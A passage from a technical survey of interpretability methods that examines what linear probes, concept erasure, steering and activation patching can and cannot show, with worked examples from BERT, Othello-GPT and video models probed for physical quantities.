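where $c$ lists the covariance of each activation with the label. The vector $w$ gives the weights of the least-squares probe, and $c$ points from one class mean to the other. LEACE thus reads the label along one direction and subtracts it along another. In the example $w = (-1, 1)$ and $c = (0, 1)$, so LEACE turns $(a, a+z)$ into $(a, a)$. This removes $z$, keeps $a$, and changes the activations by a mean squared distance of 1. Setting the second activation to zero would also remove $z$, but with a distance of 2.

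*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection along the difference between the class means removed gender from word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of iterative projection, and better preserved which words were close to each other.

The guarantee doesn't cover every way of scoring a probe. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can have an informative AUROC even when the class means are equal. Suppose a probe gives four examples of class A the scores 3, −1, −1 and −1, and gives four examples of class B a score of 0 each. Both means are 0, but the AUROC for ranking B above A is 0.75, and a threshold at −0.5 classifies seven of the eight examples correctly.

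### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested which properties BERT relies on when it predicts words. They used iterative projection to remove the directions that encode one property at a time from the last layer's activations, then had BERT predict the words from what remained. BERT could see the words it was predicting, and with nothing removed it reproduced them 94% of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

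| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

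Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can read but the network doesn't seem to use. The probes' accuracy was well above the roughly 59% expected from guessing, yet removing this information didn't hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. By contrast, removing information about parts of speech or named entities did far more damage than removing random directions.

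The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence. BERT's layers have 768 activations, so removing 738 directions leaves almost nothing, and removing random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much. When the test was repeated with the words hidden, as they are in BERT's training, all 768 directions were removed, and accuracy fell from 57% to 4.7% in both the test and the control. For broad parts of speech, the effect remained with the words hidden. Accuracy fell from 57% to 33%, compared with 55% when random directions were removed.

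In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the removed label back to the network and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for four of the six properties and almost fully, to 93%, for detailed parts of speech. It recovered to only 74% for grammatical relations, so removing that label had evidently removed other information too.

The study also found almost no relation between how well a probe reads a property and how much removing that property matters, with a rank correlation of about 0.09. But with only six properties, a correlation would have to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the phrase boundary result is better evidence than the correlation.

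The choice of removal method can change the conclusion. *LEACE* repeats the experiment on BERT with 18 parts of speech, one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of iterative projection removed 360 dimensions, and a probe could still do better than guessing. The LEACE method removed 17 dimensions. Iterative projection harmed BERT most at layer 6, while LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Neither pattern matches the results of ordinary probes, which predict parts of speech best from earlier layers.

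Even a gentle removal of part-of-speech information at an early layer can have little effect because later layers recompute it from the surrounding words. *LEACE* therefore also describes concept scrubbing, which erases this information at every layer in turn. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte of text.

| Model | Unchanged | Random directions erased | Parts of speech erased | Word frequencies only |
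|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

The paper calls this strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. The result is less clear for Pythia, which ended up worse than a baseline that uses only token frequency (last column). A model that had lost only grammar could still favour common words over rare ones, so the erasure must have disrupted Pythia in other ways too. The random control is also weak, because a few random directions out of thousands usually carry very little of what the activations encode.

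### When removal misleads

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that using a probe to remove a property can damage a network that never used the property, because the probe may rely on correlated features even when the property's own feature is enough for perfect accuracy. They prove that probes can rely on correlated features in this way when trained to maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples.

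For example, suppose a layer stores a person's gender as $g$ and profession as $p$. Nine in ten women have $(g, p) = (1, 1)$ and the rest have $(3, -1)$, while men have the same values with the signs reversed. A probe for gender that reads only $g$ is always right, with a margin of 1. A probe that weights $g$ and $p$ equally is also always right, but its margin is 1.41, so training tends toward it. Projecting out its direction turns both $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ into $(0, 0)$. A profession classifier that reads only $p$ was always right before the projection, but now it can't classify nine in ten people. Someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude from this drop in accuracy that the classifier had been using gender.

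Neither of Elazar and colleagues' controls is sure to catch this error. Removing random directions from a large layer would mostly miss the profession feature. If the researcher gave the gender label back and retrained the classifier, the classifier could add the label to what remains of $p$ and again be right about everyone, which would seem to confirm that gender was the missing information.

LEACE does better here but doesn't solve the problem. It turns $(1, 1)$ into $(-0.2, 0.2)$, so the profession classifier is still right, but a little noise could change its answer. Any method that prevents linear probes from reading gender must also remove the correlation between profession and gender.

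Kumar and colleagues confirmed the failure in practice. Like Ravichander and colleagues, they trained classifiers on data in which the property never varied, so the classifiers couldn't rely on it. One classifier predicted whether two sentences contradict each other, and the property to remove was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". If these words correlated at all with contradiction in the data used for removal, iterative projection eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. Accuracy on two sets of tweets fell below 60%. These results come from many rounds of projection, so they cast the most doubt on studies that remove hundreds of directions.

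Linear removal can also leave behind a variable that the network uses. After Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but an MLP still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. A layer can hold a variable in a form that no linear probe can read, as the layer that stored only velocity did with kinetic energy. Later layers are nonlinear and could still use it, so when linear removal has no effect, the network may be using a nonlinear copy. *LEACE* conjectures that no general method can erase every such copy without destroying other information.

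Removing a property also produces activations the network has never had to process. In the four-row example, LEACE gives (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which no real input produces. LEACE also makes some vectors longer. In early experiments with scrubbing every layer, the activations of some models grew until the computation failed. Mixing LEACE with an ordinary projection, which can't lengthen a vector, fixed this. Milder disturbances of the same kind would be harder to notice, and would look like evidence that the network needed the property.

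### Steering

Steering changes a variable instead of removing it. The researcher adds a multiple of some direction $v$ to the activations while the network runs,

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

and checks whether the output changes as predicted. If $v$ stands for a ball's velocity, for example, a positive $\alpha$ should make a video network predict that the ball travels further. Lee and colleagues cite a well-known case in which researchers strengthened a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and its answers turned to the bridge. Interventions on the Othello network and on video models follow the same logic.

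A removal experiment can mislead by destroying something else that the network needs, and general damage usually looks much the same whatever the researcher removed. Steering complements removal because a specific, predicted change in the output is harder to produce by accident. Damage becomes an unlikely explanation if larger values of $\alpha$ also give proportionally larger changes and a random direction of the same length does nothing similar.

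However, a probe's weights are often a poor choice for $v$, as the layer of stored positions showed. In the four-row example, adding the weights (−1, 1) would also lower $a$. To change $z$ alone, the researcher has to add a multiple of (0, 1), the direction between the class means. So if steering along the probe's weights fails, that is weak evidence that the network ignores the variable. Lee and colleagues note that for sentiment and toxicity, both probing and steering work best in the middle layers of language models, but this doesn't show that they work best along the same direction.

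An intervention along a probe's direction can also succeed when the network doesn't use the property the probe was trained to read. For example, a probe for truth may get most of its score from how closely two words are associated. Pushing the model's activations along that direction then shifts the association, which may change the model's answers even if they don't depend on whether a statement is true.

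A large push can also change the output through a connection that the network never normally uses. Suppose velocities in real videos lie between −5 and 5, and a unit in the next layer computes $\max(0, v - 10)$. The unit is 0 for every real video, but raising the velocity by 20 switches it on, and the output may then change. Keeping the altered value within the range found in real videos prevents this failure, but it doesn't guarantee that the activations as a whole are realistic.

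### Directions that work without being used

Researchers can avoid choosing $\alpha$ by copying a value from another input, which they call activation patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher stores a component's activations from this run and inserts them while the model reads "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. To test a single direction $v$ of length 1, the researcher copies only the part of the activations along it:

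$$h_B' = h_B + \left(v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B\right) v .$$

Makelov and colleagues show that this can work along a direction that the model doesn't use. Suppose a layer in a video network has an activation $u$ that equals the ball's velocity, but the next layer gives it a weight of zero. Another activation, $q$, is 0 for every real video, but the next layer would add it to the predicted position. Neither activation affects the network's predictions for real videos. Now patch along the direction halfway between them, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, from a video with velocity 6 into one with velocity 2:

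| | $u$ | $q$ | Shift in predicted position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before patching | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Patching only the direction | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Patching both activations | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The difference in $u$ makes the patch large, and the weight on $q$ turns the patch into a change in the output. The prediction shifts just as it would if the network used velocity. Copying both activations in full has no effect on the prediction, which shows that the shift is misleading in this example.

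Because $q$ never varies, a ridge probe for velocity would put all its weight on $u$, and steering along $u$ would do nothing. The risk is greater when researchers search for the direction that changes the output most, because that search favors directions that include some of $q$. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a language model on the task of identifying which person in a sentence receives something. The direction lay in a component that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They found the same effect in factual recall, which may explain why editing a model's weights can change which fact it recalls, even when the edited layer doesn't store that fact.

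In these cases, the component might instead contain two directions that both carry the variable and normally cancel out, so that patching one of them reveals something real. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but implausible, because their results suggest that many components would need to contain such perfectly cancelling pairs. They don't reject patching single directions, but they warn against relying on the change in output alone. For the same task, they found one direction that did seem to carry the relevant information, and checked it by tracing how other components write and read it. They also consider patching safer in the residual stream, the running total to which each transformer component adds its output.

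### Interventions with a nonlinear map

Networks may store variables nonlinearly, so researchers can also intervene through a nonlinear map. They convert the activations into new coordinates, change the one that stands for the variable, and convert them back. A common test compares the network with a proposed algorithm. Researchers run both on one input, replace an intermediate value in each with the value computed from another input, and count how often the final outputs agree.

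*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network passes this test for any algorithm that gives the same outputs. One assumption is that different inputs have different activations. The map can then identify the input from the activations and produce new activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. In effect, the map carries out the algorithm itself, just as an overly powerful probe can compute the label itself.

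Their experiments show that this problem occurs in practice. On the task of working out who receives something, the swaps gave the predicted output 100% of the time in language models with random weights. The method also succeeded on the smallest trained models they tested, which can't do the task. An intervention can therefore work perfectly without showing how the network normally computes its answer.

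Sutter and colleagues note that the problem doesn't arise if the map must be linear. This favours interventions along a linear probe's direction, but only if we assume that the network stores the variable linearly. A successful intervention can't justify restricting the map to be linear, because the intervention is informative only under that restriction. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow, but they found that simpler maps were enough for perfect agreement as training progressed. This result may help, since comparing the simplest successful map for a trained network with that for a random one would at least measure what training had changed.

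## What does a failed linear probe show?

A linear probe can do no better than guessing on a layer that determines the target exactly. For example, the layer that stored only a ball's velocity determines the ball's kinetic energy, yet a linear probe for the energy had an $R^2$ of 0. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that the network lacks the information. The failure has at least five possible causes:

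| Cause | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The layer lacks the information | An image network has discarded small differences in brightness | Stronger probes on the layer fail too, but a network trained on the raw input succeeds |
| The layer holds the information in a nonlinear form | The layer stores velocity and the target is energy | An MLP or quadratic probe succeeds |
| The target is in unsuitable coordinates | The target is an angle in degrees | A linear probe succeeds once the researcher rewrites the target |
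| Pooling destroyed the information | The researcher averaged over positions and the target is an object's position | A probe on the unpooled activations succeeds |
| The probe had too few examples | The layer has thousands of activations and the data set has 200 clips | The probe fits its training data, and its test score rises with more examples |

### Exclusive-or and angles

Suppose a layer stores whether the ball in a clip starts on the left and whether it ends on the left, and the target is whether it changed sides. The target is the exclusive-or of the two stored variables, meaning it is "yes" when exactly one of them is "yes". The four combinations form the corners of a square in which opposite corners share a label, and no linear probe can produce that labelling. If the combinations are equally common, a logistic probe gives every clip a 50% probability of a change, however many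 examples it is trained on. An MLP probe can get every clip right. A linear probe can too if the data set only includes balls that start on the left, because changing sides is then the same as ending on the right. When a probe fails on a whole data set but succeeds on parts of it, the target may be a combination of two variables that the probe can't compute.

With an angle, the problem is how the researcher writes the target. Suppose a layer stores a ball's direction of motion $\theta$ as two activations, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, and all directions are equally common. The best linear probe for $\theta$ in degrees, from 0 to 360, is

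$$\hat{\theta} = 180 - \frac{360}{\pi}\sin\theta .$$

If a layer stores evenly spread directions as their sine and cosine, a linear probe for the angle in degrees, from 0 to 360, has an $R^2$ of $6/\pi^2$, or about 0.61. A researcher could easily conclude from this that the representation is noisy, when it is exact. The probe predicts 178 for 1° and 182 for 359°, because these directions are almost the same but their numbers are at opposite ends of the scale. Linear probes for the sine and cosine would each have an $R^2$ of 1, and the researcher could compute the angle from the two. But if the layer stored the angle as a number, these probes would have an $R^2$ of 0.61 for the sine and 0 for the cosine.

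*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) describes a similar choice for gravity. Its example is a hypothetical network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a unit that holds the square of the distance. The unit could count as a nonlinear representation of the distance, or as a linear representation of the squared distance that Newton's law uses. It determines both the distance and the force exactly, but if distances are spread evenly between 1 and 3, a linear probe on it has an $R^2$ of 0.98 for the distance and only 0.74 for the force, which is proportional to $1/r^2$.

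### Days of the week on a circle

Language models store some concepts on circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such features with sparse autoencoders, which break each activation down into a few directions from a large learned set. They grouped similar directions and plotted the activations that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each lay in order around a circle.

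Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A circle can't split into independent parts, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other. They describe the circles for days and months as linear because a linear map can read the plane each one lies in, but nonlinear because one direction isn't enough to represent them. If the seven days are equally common and evenly spaced around the circle, a linear classifier can identify every day, but a linear probe for the day's number, from 1 to 7, has an $R^2$ of 0.66. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that the models use these circles to add days and months.

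If a probe can read the day of the week as an angle on a circle, that doesn't show that the model also represents the angles that fall between days. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by moving the activations at an early layer around the weekday circle in equal steps. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as it would if the model had seven separate states.

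A probe restricted to the circle would also miss most of the model's information about the time of day. Engels and colleagues had found that earlier times shift a day's activations towards the previous day. Gupta and colleagues found the same, but the shifts were at most 6.3°, compared with 44–60° between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. About 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the circle's plane. Steering in that part of the activations changed the model's predicted hour by one to two hours, while steering along the circle had almost no effect.

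Lee and colleagues list other formats in their survey. Some language models arrange numbers along a spiral when adding them, and a small recurrent network stored each token's position in concentric layers.

### The Othello network

The best-known failed linear probe comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move turns over any opposing discs that it traps in a straight line between two of the player's own, so a disc can change colour many times. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer language model on nothing but lists of moves. (The survey by Lee and colleagues gives it seven layers.)

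The main version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another version on data that left out all games starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The table gives the lowest error in percent at any layer.

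| Network | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The linear probes seem to have learned little about colour. Whether a square is occupied depends only on whether the move list includes it, and even an untrained network preserves much of that information. Always answering "empty" is wrong 47% of the time, so a probe that identified every occupied square but assigned colours at random would be wrong about 23.5% of the time. The best linear probe's error rate was only 3 points lower.

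The MLP probes can't have computed the board state from the moves alone, or they would have done better on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

To test whether the network uses this board, they changed the state of one square at a time. At every layer from the fourth on, they adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the MLP probe's output matched the new board. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the new board, counting as errors any illegal moves it included and any legal moves it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The method also worked on boards that no legal game can produce, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59.

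Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on the same network to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Accuracy at the best layer was 99.6%, compared with 75.0% for linear probes with black and white labels and 98.7% for MLP probes. The rules treat both players alike, so a network that represents discs this way can use the same computation for every turn.

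The two kinds of label differ by an exclusive-or. Let $s$ be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, and let $m$ be 1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for one of the opponent's. A disc's colour is then

$$c = s \times m,$$

where 1 means black and −1 means white. Because the players take turns, $m$ alone says almost nothing about colour over a whole game. In an earlier blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has a Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023), Nanda suggested that the MLP probe had read $s$ and $m$ and combined them itself. In support, a linear probe for colour was nearly perfect when Nanda trained and tested it only on positions with black to move. It also worked fairly well with white to move, once Nanda reversed its answers.

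If this is right, the MLP probe computed part of the answer itself, and testing it on an untrained network couldn't reveal this. An untrained network doesn't compute which discs belong to which player, so the probe had no $m$ to combine with $s$. A poor score on an untrained network shows that the probe can't do the whole task from the input, but the probe may still do the last step when the network is trained.

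The untrained baseline that Nanda and colleagues report is hard to interpret. Linear probes on the untrained network were right at most 37% of the time, but a properly fitted probe should do at least as well as always guessing each square's most common state, which is right 61.8% of the time. Their interventions are better evidence. They added a multiple of the linear probe's direction to the activations at each layer, instead of using gradient descent. The table gives the average number of errors per position.

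| Edit to the board | No intervention | Gradient descent with the MLP probe | Adding the linear probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues' intervention was good evidence that the network uses the board state, but its success didn't show that the network stores the board state nonlinearly, because adding a fixed direction to the activations worked at least as well.

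Probes still failed in some cases even with the right labels. Their accuracy fell towards the end of the game, and the network often computed legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes first read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty, so the network may not finish computing the board. Interventions late in the game also worked, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99, so the network still uses the board to some extent. Later researchers asked whether Othello networks rely on the board when they adapt to a new task.

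### When a stronger probe succeeds

In the Othello case, relabelling the discs showed what the MLP probe had added. Usually researchers know of no such relabelling and see only that a stronger probe does better. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) probed six video networks for whether a video is physically possible. The V-JEPA networks learned to predict activations for hidden parts of a video, the VideoMAE networks learned to reconstruct hidden pixels, and LTX-Video is a diffusion model that generates video.

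One of the tests uses Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), a set of paired similar videos in which one video is possible and the other isn't. A probe must classify both videos correctly to get credit for the pair, so guessing each video separately scores 25% and always giving the same answer scores 0%. The linear and MLP probes received the average of the network's token vectors. The temporal attentive probe, a small transformer, received the separate tokens. One of its layers lets tokens exchange information, and another combines them into an answer. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each probe classified correctly at the network layer where it did best.

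| Network | Linear | MLP | Temporal attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 47.5 | 87.7 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 47.9 | 86.3 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 43.2 | 71.9 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | 35.8 | 64.7 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 36.0 | 66.4 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video | 50.2 | 68.6 | 83.0 |

The averaged activations contain information that the linear probe misses, since the MLP probe received the same vectors. But that information may be much simpler than physical plausibility. Suppose an object goes behind a screen in half the pairs and nothing does in the other half. When the screen lifts at the end, one video in each pair shows an object and the other shows an empty space. A video is possible if its start and end match, which is the opposite of an exclusive-or. If a layer stores only whether an object was present at the start and whether one was present at the end, an MLP probe can classify every pair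 correctly. A linear probe can classify at most half of them correctly, because an object at the end has to raise the score for "possible" in one kind of pair and lower it in the other.

Such a layer records what the video showed, and the probe supplies the rule that objects don't vanish. The linear scores of 36–50% and the large gains from MLP probes are consistent with this explanation, but Punzo and colleagues didn't test it. MVP also includes many other kinds of events.

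To control for probe capacity, Punzo and colleagues shuffled the labels within each pair and retrained the attentive probe, which then classified only 9–17% of pairs correctly. Like other controls with shuffled labels, this rules out leaked test data, but the probe could still have learned a physical rule from the real labels. Training the attentive probe on an untrained network would be more informative, though the Othello case shows that even this control can miss a final step computed by the probe. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that the attentive probe's greater capacity limits what they can conclude from its scores.

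Other controls show that the probes rely on more than single frames. Repeating one frame throughout the clip lowered the attentive probes' scores by at least 72 points, and shuffling the frames lowered them by 14–49 points. But either the network or the attentive probe could have compared the frames.

The attentive probe also avoids the loss of information from pooling. If an activation is 1 in the first frame and 3 in the second, its average is 2, the same as when the order is reversed. Averaging can therefore remove information about order unless the network also encodes it elsewhere in its activations. The attentive probe has both more information and more capacity than the MLP probe, so its lead of 7–27 points can't be attributed to either alone. A linear probe on the separate tokens would help distinguish the two effects, if there were enough examples to train it.

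In a second test, IntPhys2, a small data set may have held back the stronger probe. Each scene has two possible and two impossible clips, and a probe succeeds if it ranks both possible clips above both impossible ones. For V-JEPA, the linear probe succeeded on 48.4% of scenes and the MLP probe on 45.8%. An MLP probe can approximate any linear one, so its lower score doesn't mean that the activations gave it less information to use. The probes had only 604 training clips, compared with 5,930 for MVP. The difference could also be noise, because the test set had only 51 scenes.

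### When stronger probes fail too

If stronger probes also fail, the activations may lack the information. Yao, Polesello and colleagues studied this in *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) using TC-Bench, a data set of infrared satellite images of tropical cyclones from 1980 to 2024. They probed image networks for the air pressure at a storm's centre, which is lower in stronger storms. Linear probes did worse on intense storms, those below 980 hectopascals (hPa), than on moderate ones.

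They then tried stronger probes on DINOv3, the image network with the best linear results, and probed networks trained on video. The table gives the average absolute error as a fraction of the standard deviation of pressure.

| Network | Probe | Moderate storms | Intense storms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | MLP | 0.382 | 0.473 |
| DINOv3 | Small transformer | 0.284 | 0.503 |
| VideoMAE | Linear | 0.333 | 0.434 |
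| V-JEPA 2 | Linear | 0.235 | 0.334 |
| X-CLIP | Linear | 0.251 | 0.353 |

The transformer probe did better than the MLP probe on moderate storms but slightly worse on intense ones, so a nonlinear format is unlikely to be the whole problem. Yao and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged the vectors for all patches of the image instead of using the network's single summary vector. There were 53,200 examples, balanced between the two groups, so a shortage of data is also unlikely to be the cause. A network trained from scratch on the images had an error of about 0.4 on intense storms, so the images contain information about those storms' pressure.

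The activations also varied less among intense storms. To measure this, Yao and colleagues took the variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of the activations along their $n$ principal directions and computed the effective number of dimensions:

$$D = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_n)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots + \lambda_n^2}.$$

The participation ratio is 2 for two directions with equal variance and about 1.2 for two with variances of 9 and 1. In DINOv3, it fell by about 60% for intense storms, and the activations of different storms moved closer together. Intense storms often look alike, with a clear eye surrounded by cloud, even when their pressures differ.

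This evidence points to the activations, but it shows a loss of precision, not a complete absence of information. The way the researchers divided the storms may also explain part of the higher error. Pressures in the data range from 872 to 1,024 hPa, so intense storms span 108 hPa and moderate ones only 44. A predictor that explained the same share of variance in both groups would probably make larger errors on intense storms. The error of the network trained from scratch would be a better guide if Yao and colleagues had also reported it for moderate storms. They also divided that error by the standard deviation of its own evaluation set, so it isn't directly comparable with the probes' errors. V-JEPA 2's error of 0.334 is another reason not to extend the conclusion about DINOv3 to every network.

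### Features that the network uses but stores weakly

A probe can also do badly on a variable that the network has learned well and needs for its task. In 2024, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to compute several features of the same input, some simple and some complex. The networks learned all of them equally well, but features that were simpler or learned earlier usually accounted for much more of the variation in the activations. A feature's strength in the activations is therefore a poor measure of how much the network relies on it.

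Suppose a layer stores a simple feature as 1 or −1 and a complex one as 0.1 or −0.1, and the next layer makes up for the difference with a weight ten times as large. The network then uses both equally. But a ridge probe with a penalty $\lambda$ of 0.1 per training example has an $R^2$ of 0.99 for the simple feature and only 0.17 for the complex one. The penalty shrinks the predictions for the complex feature without changing their signs, so a researcher who measured accuracy would see no failure.

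Compressing the activations before probing can do more damage. The complex feature accounts for only 1% of the variance of these two activations, so a researcher who kept only the direction with the most variance would lose it completely. Scaling each activation to the same variance before fitting the probe would solve the problem in this example. In a real layer, where many features share the same activations, scaling them one by one may not be enough. Reducing the penalty would then help, if there are enough examples to keep the probe from fitting noise.

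## Which physical quantities can be read from video models?

Physics simulators avoid the disagreements over labels that can arise with probes for grammar or truth. To draw a video of a rolling ball, a simulator has to calculate the ball's position at every moment, so the researcher knows the exact speed, momentum and gravity in each clip. The researcher can also choose these values independently of the ball's colour and the background, so that appearance doesn't predict them.

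Researchers have probed two kinds of video network this way: encoders and diffusion models. Encoders, such as V-JEPA and VideoMAE, convert a finished video into activations for other programs to use. Video diffusion models usually remove noise from a latent, a compressed version of the video that a separate network produces. To probe a diffusion model on a simulated clip, researchers can compress the clip, add noise to the latent, and record the model's activations while it estimates what to remove.

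### Speed and direction in video encoders

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, probed V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. One task was to tell possible from impossible videos in IntPhys, a benchmark whose impossible videos show objects vanishing, changing shape or jumping to another place. Probe accuracy was close to chance in the early layers, then rose sharply to about 85–95% around a third of the way through the network. The researchers call this region the Physics Emergence Zone. Accuracy declined towards the output. It rose similarly for probes that detect shuffled frames, but not for probes that count objects.

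The motion dataset had 392 simulated clips, seen from above, of a ball moving at constant velocity in one of eight directions and at one of seven speeds. Linear probes on the averaged activations could read speed from the early layers, but direction only from the emergence zone on. The probes predicted the sine and cosine of the direction, so its late appearance wasn't caused by writing the angle in degrees.

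A layer that stored only the ball's positions would give the opposite result. In this data set, linear probes on it would have an $R^2$ of 0.8 for the sine and cosine of the direction but 0 for the speed. Averaging over the picture may explain the difference. Each token in V-JEPA 2 covers two successive frames, so a single layer can respond to how much the picture changes between them. The total change depends on the ball's speed but not on its direction. Results from probes on single patches fit this explanation, since early layers held direction in a form tied to each patch's location. From the emergence zone on, a probe trained on one half of the picture also worked on the other half.

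An untrained network or a simple calculation on the pixels could also respond to the amount of change, so comparing layers and tasks doesn't show how much of the early score for speed came from training. The acceleration result has a different weakness. Every accelerating ball started at rest and moved for the same two thirds of a second, so its acceleration was exactly proportional to its average speed. A probe that read only average speed would get a perfect score for acceleration.

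Joseph and colleagues also tested what the emergence zone does. They stopped each token in the zone's layers from using information from nearby tokens, then measured what probes could still read. The table gives spatial distances in patches and temporal distances in slots of two frames.

| Attention removed | Direction ($R^2$) | Possible or impossible (% correct) | Photo category (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
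| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Within 3 time slots | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Within 3 patches and 1 time slot | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

They conclude that direction and plausibility depend on a shared mechanism. The table only partly supports this, because the two tasks fail under different conditions. Removing attention between time slots up to three apart reduced performance on plausibility to chance but left most of the information about direction. The combined removal nearly eliminated the information about direction but left performance on plausibility above chance. The edits were also large, since with eight time slots, the first removal blocks 44 of the 64 possible pairs. Photographs are a weak control for edits this large, because a still picture presumably looks the same in every slot, so distant slots can replace nearby ones.

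### Counting and steering the directions

The weights of the direction and plausibility probes were nearly perpendicular, with average angles of about 69–75° in most layers. The angles between the speed and plausibility probes were about 80–83°. The overlap was no greater than expected between random subspaces of the same sizes. Joseph and colleagues take this as evidence that the network doesn't reuse motion variables to compute plausibility.

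Perpendicular weights are weak evidence that two probes read different variables. If a layer stores the same variable in two activations, one probe can use weights (1, 0) and another (0, 1). These weights are perpendicular, but both probes read the same variable. The correlation between the two probes' predictions on the same videos would be a better measure.

The researchers used iterative projection to count the dimensions that encode direction. They report 40–50 dimensions in the emergence zone and up to 80 near the output, compared with about 20 for plausibility. But this method often removes far more dimensions than necessary, as it did for parts of speech in BERT. For a target made of two numbers, a sine and a cosine, the LEACE method would need to remove only two dimensions to stop every linear probe from recovering the target. The count also varies with the settings. Two analyses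 of the same layer of one V-JEPA 2 model gave 50 and 136 dimensions.

In a steering test, Joseph and colleagues edited the activations so that every clip would seem to show motion at 90°. They checked the result with a probe trained on separate clips. The average distance of its readings from 90° fell from 82.9° to 11.9° when they edited along the weights of 20 successive probes, but stayed above 50° with five or fewer. They conclude that steering the direction of motion takes dozens of coordinated changes. That may be true only of steering along probe weights. The difference between the average activations for two directions is a single vector, and adding it would move any linear probe's average reading for one direction to its average reading for the other.

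The separate probe is a better check than reusing the one that guided the edit, but it still measures a reading and not anything the network does. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, is a clearer case of the problem. Alam trained a plausibility probe on the smaller VideoMAE-base and added the probe's own normalised weight vector, multiplied by $\alpha$, to every token. The score of a probe with weights $w$ then becomes

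$$w^\top\left(h + \alpha \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}\right) + b = w^\top h + b + \alpha \lVert w \rVert .$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, the probe will classify every video as impossible, whatever the network does with those activations. Alam also found that edits after layer 5 had no effect and took this as evidence that the representation is in layer 5. But the probe read layer 5's activations, which edits to later layers can't change. The plausibility score also didn't rise sharply in this network. It was 69.8% at the first layer and 70.1% at the best layer.

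### What three video generators make readable

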